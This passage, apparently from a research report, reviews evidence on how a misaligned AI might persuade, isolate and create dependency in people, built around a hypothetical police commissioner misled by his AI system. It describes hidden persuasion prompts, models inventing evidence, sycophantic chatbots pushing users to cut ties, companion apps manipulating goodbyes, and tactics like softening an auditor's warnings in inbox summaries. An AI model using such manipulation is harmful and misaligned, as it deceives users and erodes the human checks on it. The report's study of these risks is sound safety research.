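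Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but left it nearly as good at refuting them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did argue for a theory, it could still raise belief by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as the briefing to the police commissioner did.

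Developers' choices also made a large difference. When Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points.

The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a model had argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a model had promoted the theory, the proportion rose by no more than nine points, and the increases could have been due to chance. People may have worried about their reputations, or been less convinced than their ratings implied. Either explanation is a problem for the memetic cocoon scenario, in which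 people who are persuaded in private must also recruit others.

People may keep trusting an adviser that is repeatedly wrong because they don't notice its mistakes. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt it had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose slightly more among people the model had argued into a theory than among those it had argued out of one.

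These participants had no chance to see the advice fail. Someone who uses an assistant every day soon learns when its spreadsheet formula doesn't work. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Perhaps the frequent users had learned from its errors, though they may have differed from other people in many ways. Experience also offers little protection against a system that is reliable about spreadsheets but misleading about things its user can never check, because its good record on spreadsheets would be a reason to believe it about the rest.

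### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss the subject on which the AI was to influence them. In ordinary use, a model has to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk looking odd. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion under these conditions. It used stealth persuasion, which means arguing for a position within ordinary conversation without disclosing the aim.

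They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and image features, on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who could bring over their preferences from whichever assistant they already used. For the first four weeks everyone used the service as it was, so that they would get to know it. In August 2026 the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

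- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people, the control group, kept the unmodified chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Under the hidden instruction, the model was to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and then add a sentence or two for or against basic income "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose.

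The researchers chose a subject, basic income, on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into everyday talk about work and money. Even so, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in the group. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. The researchers estimate that in a referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would change the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

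The smaller figure is only just distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.069 SD. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. There was also no sign that small effects accumulated. Participants answered a question about basic income in each of seven weekly surveys, and there was no detectable difference between the groups in any week and no upward trend.

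### Receiving a message and accepting it

Persuasion can fail because people never receive the message or because it doesn't convince them. Laboratory experiments remove the first problem by having every participant sit through the argument, but it was a large problem in the field experiment. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The share rose to 60 per cent after the researchers gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics about money. Other issues would have offered even fewer openings, since immigration came up in about 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

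But missed messages explain only part of the result. With the hidden instruction, the share of participants who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side rose by about 51 percentage points. If the argument had moved each of these participants by 0.36 SD, as the open conversation did, the average effect across the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD, but it was 0.034 SD. Non-delivery therefore roughly halved the effect. The remaining gap, a factor of about five, arose because the message moved the people who received it much less than the open conversation did.

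The message was probably too slight. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, and earlier experiments had linked persuasion to the number of claims. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

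Some of the effect may also have faded before anyone measured it. The researchers questioned people within minutes of the open conversation, but often weeks after a stealth one. Among participants whose conversations gave an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before questioning, those who received the argument moved by an estimated 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who discussed the economy that day may have differed from the rest.

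In a trial during the third week, Velez and colleagues had used a similar instruction to make the chatbot praise social media, and paid participants to discuss it. Opinions moved by 0.168 SD, and the difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later. So a hidden instruction can have a larger and fairly durable effect if the user is already discussing the subject the instruction targets.

The experiment tested only one policy, and the researchers expect even less movement on a more divisive one. Other features may have made the effect smaller than a determined developer could achieve. The prompt was deliberately restrained, and neither model had the extra training in persuasion that AISI found so effective. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, and some sensed the chatbot's aim, which matters for detection. The researchers dropped a survey planned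 for four weeks after the experiment because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

### The missing effect in public life

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found almost no evidence that campaigns or governments were changing many minds with AI around the American midterm elections. This is surprising if AI can beat champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly, and in key races Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted.

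An election result is a poor measure of this, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and an advertisement is not a conversation. A campaign that used chatbots to text voters provides more direct evidence. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand contacted. The Moonies may have kept a larger share of their visitors for two years, but that share counts only people who had already come in person.

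Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda by foreign groups using its models, which found that none of five operations reached a sizable real audience. That report predates the models that beat the debaters, but better arguments would not have helped operations that reached so few people. Simon likewise thinks getting attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though the AI's arguments cost almost nothing.

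An assistant with hundreds of millions of users doesn't have to seek people out, but they mostly come to it about things other than politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent were requests for advice on how to vote. An AI that wanted to change a nation's politics through small talk would run out of opportunities, as the chatbot in the field experiment did.

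### A chosen target and a concrete request

A misaligned AI might not need to persuade the general public. The stealth chatbot had to shift the average opinion of more than a thousand people on a subject that most of them never raised. The police commissioner, by contrast, asks for a briefing on the audit, expects to read several pages, and has to make a decision at the end. The briefing is certain to reach him, and it can be as long and as full of facts as the messages that worked in the laboratory.

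The two cases also differ in the system's goal and in the person's history with it. The chatbot aimed to change opinions, whereas the commissioner's system has to get his signature, and the petition experiments suggest that getting people to act is a separate task from persuading them. The commissioner has also relied on his system's advice for two years. Participants in the field experiment had known their chatbot for four weeks before the persuasion began, and their trust in it had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. A longer attachment raises the question of dependency.

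*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such a system could also influence a person's close allies and constituents, and nearly everything he reads. No experiment on the public has come near this. The closest may be a covert study by researchers in Zurich, who had GPT-4o post under false identities on an online forum where people invite others to change their views. As Linch recounts, its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users. Nobody had paid the readers for their attention, but unlike most officials, they had come to hear the other side.

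People also appear to be using AI to get something specific from a chosen target. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. An employer who hires such a worker gives them access and a salary, without having to change his mind about anything. The people in these cases had their own aims, and it is hard to say how much AI contributed, but a misaligned system could ask for the same things.

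In October 2026, Linch put AI's present persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, giving more weight to its weak effects in the world than to laboratory results. Two months later, in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argued that AI could soon persuade better than the best humans, and that this ability would be key in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. The later claim is a forecast, so it is compatible with the October estimate.

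The objection to the field experiment shows that its small effect can't settle what would happen to the commissioner, but it doesn't show that the effect on him would be large. He knows more about policing than most voters know about basic income, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. He also has colleagues with an interest in telling him he is wrong. A study of professionals whom Claude advised, which bears on the question of winning over decision-makers, is closer to his situation than any experiment on the public.

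## Isolation: control over what a person hears and from whom

The police commissioner has colleagues who would tell him that his AI system is wrong, and most people who talk to a chatbot know somebody who would do the same for them. Captors and cults tried to make sure that the people they worked on did not. Isolation means cutting a person off from other people and from other sources of information, and it takes three forms:

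- Removal of people: he cannot talk to anyone outside the group, or to anyone at all.
- Removal of information: he cannot get the news, books or records that would let him check what he hears.
- Removal of dissent: he may have plenty of company, but nobody in it openly disagrees.

Arrest by the Chinese authorities separated a missionary from his friends. In prison, officials supplied most of what he could read or hear, a form of what Lifton called milieu control. He lived among cellmates who accused him every day, which made it harder to imagine that anyone would take his side than it would have been in solitary confinement.

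Residential groups also isolated people, though less completely and without locking them in. Moonie hosts stayed with their guests constantly, so guests who had doubts had little chance to discuss them with each other. The hosts were also secretive about the church, which limited what guests could check. They had little need to silence dissenters, because guests who objected could go home.

### What one ally does

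Psychologists have studied the removal of dissent on its own. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which seven to nine students sat together and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of them were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. People who judge the lines without this pressure make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time.

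About a quarter of the participants never went along with the majority. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, points out that roughly two-thirds of the answers given under pressure were independent, although the study is famous for the other third. Participants made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against a single opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but larger majorities, of up to 15, had little further effect.

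Asch then gave the subject one partner who answered truthfully, and errors fell to a quarter of their previous level, or about 9 per cent. (FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text, gives 5 per cent.) Errors also fell to 9 per cent when one member of the group chose a line that was even worse than the majority's choice. A dissenter who chose a line between the majority's and the correct one reduced errors by only about a third.

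How a subject lost his partner also mattered. When the partner supported him for six rounds and then joined the majority, the subject gave way about as often as if he had never had support. When the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment, the subject gave way more often than before, but the increase was smaller. An AI that wanted to deprive the commissioner of an ally might therefore do better to win over his deputy than to get her transferred.

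*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) is a replication with 210 students in Bern. When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, unpaid subjects erred 33 per cent of the time. Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced this to 25 per cent. The researchers also asked five political questions, and the share of subjects who said yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the group had said yes than when it had said no. For example, 72 per cent agreed that trade unions should have more power when the group agreed, but only 29 per cent did when it disagreed. The questions were fairly mild and the subjects did not know the other people in the room, so the effect might be smaller for firm convictions. Franzen and Mader did not test the effect of having an ally in the group.

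These results help explain why a group has a weaker hold on members who keep outside jobs and families. A bookkeeper who spends three evenings a week with a sect still spends her days among people who find its doctrine odd. They don't have to argue with her or know the right answer, since an occasional raised eyebrow breaks the unanimity. Because one dissenter is enough, the sect would have to silence all of them. Groups that let members keep their jobs probably also demand less of them, so the outside voices may not account for the whole difference.

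### When the majority is artificial

Experiments that replaced Asch's students with robots had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one found no significant conformity and another found that people conformed. In a third, children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist.

People seem to follow groups of AI advisers on questions they are unsure about. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants made a prediction, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AI advisers, and made a final choice. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time.

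The cases closest to Asch's are those where a participant was right at first and at least two of the three panel members were wrong. The table shows how often participants then gave up their correct answer.

| Prediction | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% |
| Second date | 68% | 35% |

One dissenting AI therefore cut the rate by about half. The effect is smaller than the one Asch found, but these questions were much harder than comparing lines. Participants were right only 64 per cent of the time before they saw any advice, so deferring to a panel was often sensible. The researchers did not randomise when the advisers agreed, and the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways. As in Asch's experiments, a larger group added little, and having five advisers did not generally increase people's reliance.

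Agreement that builds gradually can be persuasive too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, participants' opinions moved fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and least when one agent opposed them and two supported them. In another version, the two supporters switched to the opposing side one after the other. Participants in that version ended up more confident than those whose supporters stayed, perhaps because each switch felt like new evidence.

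But when the agents sounded scripted or repetitive, participants often inferred that the agents were coordinating and became more attached to their original view. Other participants dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and paid more attention to the dissenter. A misaligned AI that wanted to surround someone with artificial supporters would have to make them seem independent of one another, which is harder than creating many of them.

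A single AI may sway a person as much as a unanimous group does if it gives reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, presented moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some answered after hearing six of the researchers' helpers give the same answer on a video call. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, and for some of them it added a sentence or two of justification. The AI moved answers about as much as the six people did when it gave reasons, and less when it didn't.

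Participants also wrote their answers down privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group with the AI that gave reasons. By this report's definitions, the human majority mostly obtained compliance, whereas the AI seems to have changed what people thought, at least for the moment. But the people on the call gave no reasons, so the difference may be due mostly to the AI's reasons rather than to its being an AI. The experiment also cannot show conversion, because nobody checked whether the new judgements lasted.

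If half the people who agree aloud disagree when they answer privately on paper, a committee can look unanimous while many of its members have doubts. The commissioner might be surrounded by possible allies and have no way of knowing it, and they can't help unless they speak up.

### Isolation without walls

An AI that cannot confine someone could isolate him in four ways. It could take up the time he would have spent with other people, discredit the people he trusts, control what reaches him through mail, search and news, or supply many artificial voices that agree. The experiments with AI groups provide evidence about the fourth. Evidence about the first two comes mainly from "delusional spirals", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave a user highly confident in outlandish beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the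 Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases. None of the studies below suggests that a chatbot planned any of this, but they show how far isolation can go without a plan.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of the conversations themselves. It covers 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. One log contained 121,415 messages over 583 days, about 208 a day from both sides combined. These conversations took up much of the time that user had available for friends, without anyone having to forbid the user to see them.

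More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or endorsed their ideas. In some messages the chatbot claimed to understand the user as nobody else did, and in some it explained away evidence against the user's beliefs. While discussing whether the AI was conscious, one user showed it articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. After that, any friend who raised doubts could look naive or complicit to the user.

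In other cases, chatbots directly encouraged users to cut ties with other people. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) collects press reports, including one about a man with delusions about living in a simulation, whom a chatbot told to cut all his social ties. Another chatbot encouraged a user with bipolar disorder to cut off the people who were helping.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project collected between August 2025 and February 2026. Isolation appeared in 56.8 per cent of the reports, but the rate was 30.5 per cent in the 95 accounts by users themselves and 84.4 per cent in the 90 accounts by relatives, partners and others. Moore and colleagues do not say how many of their 19 users withdrew from other people.

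Part of this gap probably comes from the questionnaire, since the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves. People in a spiral may also fail to notice their own withdrawal, and the cases that relatives report may be more severe. Some of these people may have been lonely before they started using the chatbot, since companionship was the most common reason for using it. Because everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, the figures cannot show how often chatbot use in general leads to isolation.

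Only three of the 185 reports mention that the chatbot challenged the user's beliefs. Most of the users were talking to ChatGPT, and the reported harm was concentrated in the middle of 2025, shortly after OpenAI admitted that an update to its model GPT-4o had made it too sycophantic. Making a chatbot truthful would help but not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a formal model to show that a flattering chatbot can cause a delusional spiral even if it says only true things, because it can choose which true things to say.

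Much less is known about how spirals end. Morrin and colleagues found recovery mentioned in eight reports but do not say what brought it about. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to emotional support or work on grand theories, until some treated the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". A poster on the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), describes an "insulation from reality" in which participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. It identifies a stage called "the break" but does not count what caused it. These studies therefore do not show how often a friend, a doctor or another chatbot broke a spiral.

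Controlling a person's mail, search and news would be less conspicuous than telling him to drop his friends. Suppose the commissioner's AI system summarises his inbox. The auditor writes three pages of warnings, and the summary reads "audit office requests further discussion". The commissioner can open the original at any time, but the summary gives him no reason to. This method is fragile because the people whose messages are filtered can still reach him. An auditor who gets no answer will probably telephone, and the commissioner may then ask why he never saw the warnings. An AI could delay or soften a message with less risk of discovery than if it suppressed the message.

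### A second opinion in seconds

A prisoner in a Chinese cell had no one to tell him that his captors were wrong, whereas a chatbot user can ask a rival company's model the same question in under a minute. Rival models do give different answers. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories that its rivals promoted. Asch's results suggest that a second model could help even when it is mistaken, as long as it openly disagrees with the first. A friend can help in the same way and usually knows the user better.

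This protection works only if the user asks and takes the answer seriously. The people in the interviews had relatives who disagreed with the chatbot, but they rejected what those relatives said. Asch's subjects could see the lines for themselves, and an ally gave them the courage to report what they saw, but someone who is fully convinced has no private doubt for an ally to support.

A second model may also be less independent if the user gives it the old conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported spirals, and tested how other chatbots behaved when given those histories. Current models still showed behaviour characteristic of spirals. A user would probably get a more independent answer by asking a short, neutral question to a model that had not seen the history, though the test did not compare the two approaches.

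Errors that models share are harder for a user to avoid. Suppose two models each mislead him on one question in ten. If their errors are independent, both will mislead him on one question in a hundred. If they fail on the same questions, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both will mislead him on one in ten, and consulting the second model will only make him more confident in the first one's errors.

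Models can also lose their independence by reading one another's answers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which models debating a question abandoned correct answers. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that models followed their peers more closely than people did, and that a majority with a worse answer could quickly eliminate the group's best one.

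In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), researchers assigned 12 models to groups that differed only in colour. When answering without reasoning first, the models adopted a wrong majority answer about 14 per cent of the time if it came from their own group, and about 3 per cent if it came from the other group. Adding an ally from their own group, which had helped Asch's students resist the majority, left the rate at about 15 per cent. If the same tendency holds outside the laboratory, copies of one model would be poor checks on each other, while models that saw each other as outsiders might do better.

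The protection is weakest when one provider serves a whole organisation. Suppose the commissioner distrusts his briefing on the audit and asks his deputy, the legal office and the finance office for their views. Each consults the same system, and all three reply that the audit is flawed. In Asch's experiments three unanimous opponents produced nearly the full effect, and these three are people he knows, writing in their own words. Lee and Lee describe a related process, "trust laundering", in which people trust a claim because several agents repeat it, whatever the evidence. Asking a fourth office would not help the commissioner if it used the same system, but he could read the audit himself or telephone the auditor.

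## Dependency: when losing the source costs too much

Suppose the police commissioner does call the auditor, who convinces him that his AI system has misled him. He may still keep using the system, because it draws up the patrol rotas and nobody on his staff remembers how to do that by hand. Dependency makes it hard for people to act on what they know, even when isolation has failed to keep them from learning that something is wrong.

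Dependency means relying on one source for emotional, practical or material needs so heavily that losing it would do harm. It is emotional when a widower talks to a chatbot every evening and would grieve if he lost it, and practical when a translator has built her working day around one model. It is institutional when an organisation can't do its job without a system, whatever the staff think of it. In each case people have a reason to keep the system running. There is much less evidence about whether they would also follow its instructions.

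### Captors, groups and abusive partners

A prisoner in a Chinese cell depended on his captors for food, sleep and approval, so they could reward him with small favors. Tea and a cigarette from a judge meant a great deal to a priest whom the judge's side had mistreated. Residential cults had a similar but milder hold on their members. A full-time Moonie got his bed, meals, work and friends from the church, and leaving was hard largely because he would lose them all at once.

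Researchers who study coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other's daily life, describe similar methods in ordinary homes. The sociologist Evan Stark argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that researchers had concentrated too much on violent incidents. Many of the men he described controlled a woman's money, telephone, clothes and movements, and their violence was often frequent but minor. In 2015 Parliament made such behaviour a crime in England and Wales, even without physical violence.

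The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter tested whether alternating cruelty and kindness strengthens attachment. *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993) reports on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Six months later, the women were more attached to their former partner if his abuse had alternated with good treatment and if he had held more power in the relationship. The attachment lasted after they left but had not kept them from leaving. The study did not include women who stayed.

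This research also suggests that affection and practical dependence can each keep a person in a relationship without the other. A woman who no longer loves her partner may stay because he controls the bank account and the lease. A chatbot has no such control unless its user has made it an agent with access to his money, calendar and messages. Many people now give software that kind of access for convenience.

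### Four weeks with a warmer model

The best evidence that an AI can create emotional dependence comes from a trial by AISI and the University of Oxford, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. Its manner ranged from formal and impersonal to warm, with jokes, expressions of emotion and personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about half of them about personal matters and the rest about government policy.

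Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only four points, because the relationship-seeking models had become slightly less engaging and the others slightly more so. But attachment to the relationship-seeking models grew. Their users were about six points sadder, on average, than the other users when each week's conversations ended, and their sadness also grew faster over the month, even though they felt less and less understood.

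The researchers compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23 per cent of participants showed the pattern, but the warm models accounted for only a small part of that. The results imply a rate of roughly 25 per cent with warm (relationship-seeking) models and 21 per cent with cold (relationship-avoiding) ones, or one extra case for every 23 people. The difference between personal conversations with a warm model and political ones with a cold model is one extra case for every 11 people.

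At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Among the daily users, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with about 28 per cent of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked with a model only once. The researchers had not assigned people to these two groups at random, so daily contact may not explain the whole difference. Overall, users of warm models did not say goodbye significantly more often than users of cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest model also said goodbye, some of them probably just to be polite.

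The sadness is ambiguous too. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a study that paid £12 an hour and that nearly all of them enjoyed. But participants were randomly assigned to models, so the end of the study can't easily explain the difference between warm and cold ones.

People became most attached to models set to be moderately warm, and the typical model released in 2025 was only a little cooler. An AI trying to make people attached to it would therefore need to be only slightly warmer. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made almost no difference to attachment, perhaps because warm models seemed to remember people even without it.

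Four weeks with a warm model also raised participants' belief that AI is conscious by about five points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Most participants still did not think AI was conscious. But anyone who comes to think a model can suffer has a moral reason to oppose switching it off, besides any wish to keep talking to it.

Another four-week trial, by OpenAI and MIT, suggests that how much people use a chatbot may matter more than its manner. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT by text or by voice. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Personal conversations increased reliance in the British trial, which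 compared them with conversations about politics, but tended to go with lower emotional dependence in the American trial, which compared them with conversations on any subject.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companies have built products that discourage people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular AI companion apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the app's character, and then say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is run by a public benefit corporation to promote wellbeing,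 and none of its replies were manipulative.

The researchers then tried the same tactics on 1,161 American adults after a 15-minute chat. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent about 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 in the polite condition. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from this comparison, but it is less dramatic than it sounds because hardly anyone in the polite condition wrote anything.

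Curiosity explained most of that line's success, and anger explained some of the replies to the others. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. The least effective tactic, a plea that the chatbot existed only for the user and needed him, held people for 42 seconds. Three-quarters of those who replied to a manipulative farewell repeated that they were leaving. In another of the experiments, clinging or coercive language also made people more inclined to give up the app. The participants were new to the chatbot, so someone who had talked to it for a year might respond differently, but the results suggest that a misaligned AI would gain little by begging users to stay.

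### Dependence in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, to see how often such patterns arise outside experiments. Claude models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones, so researchers did not have to read private messages.

Under the study's definition, a person is disempowered in a given situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly measure whether the conversation was of a kind that could disempower someone. The models also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. The table shows how often each pattern reached the severe level, with figures from Anthropic's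 summary of the study.

| Pattern | What counts as severe | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or has badly impaired judgement | 1 in 300 |
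| Attachment | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild forms of the three distortions were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In reality distortion, Claude mostly agreed with the user. For example, a user would describe a plot against him, and Claude would reply that the evidence was conclusive. In action distortion, Claude typically wrote whole messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Some of the most dependent users asked Claude whether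 to shower or eat first.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations that a user had adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600 that a user had acted against their own values. People who had sent messages that Claude drafted often regretted it, and some complained that the messages did not sound like them. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs still believed them afterward.

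The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements against their own values, but not when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. So a company that relied on complaints would miss the people most thoroughly misled. Training may not correct the problem either. Developers steer training with preference models, which predict what people will like. The researchers tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and selecting the replies it scored highest made little difference to how disempowering the replies were.

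These rates are per conversation, so they do not show how many people are affected. One dependent person may open 20 conversations a day and be counted 20 times, while another may show no sign of dependence in any single conversation. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. Potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users had rated, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the mix of users who give ratings had changed.

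Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing these people to do anything. They asked what to do, and it told them. Most of this is therefore not manipulation, but it would make manipulation easy. Such a user already sends whatever message the system writes, so a misaligned system would only have to change the content.

### From attachment to obedience

None of this shows that attachment makes people obey. Kirk and colleagues' participants also had weekly conversations about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity and about staying in the study. Those conversations could have provided a direct test, but the researchers left the results for a separate paper.

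The other evidence is indirect. In the Claude conversations, more attached users were more likely to show signs of having acted on what they read, and only authority projection had a similarly strong link with such signs. But these users were following advice they had asked for, and a crisis may make a person both cling to a chatbot and act rashly. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar correlation in an experiment where chatbots asked for charitable donations. Each additional point of felt closeness was associated with a donation about one euro larger. Yet pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more money than cheerful ones, even though people trusted them less, so donations did not depend only on people liking the chatbot.

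People may also grant a machine's request without any bond to it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people talked with a robot that behaved either sociably or like a machine, and then had the chance to switch it off. They were more inclined to leave it on if it objected. They hesitated longest when the objection came from a robot that had behaved like a machine, which is the opposite of what one would expect if affection were the cause. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a few minutes with an AI they had never met got thousands of people to act.

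Attachment therefore seems unnecessary for small favours, and nobody has shown that it is enough for large ones. But an attached user already wants the AI to stay, which would also serve a misaligned AI's goals. She would resist its removal without being persuaded, though she might well refuse to give it her employer's passwords. So emotional dependency probably matters most when a company is deciding whether to switch a model off.

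### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

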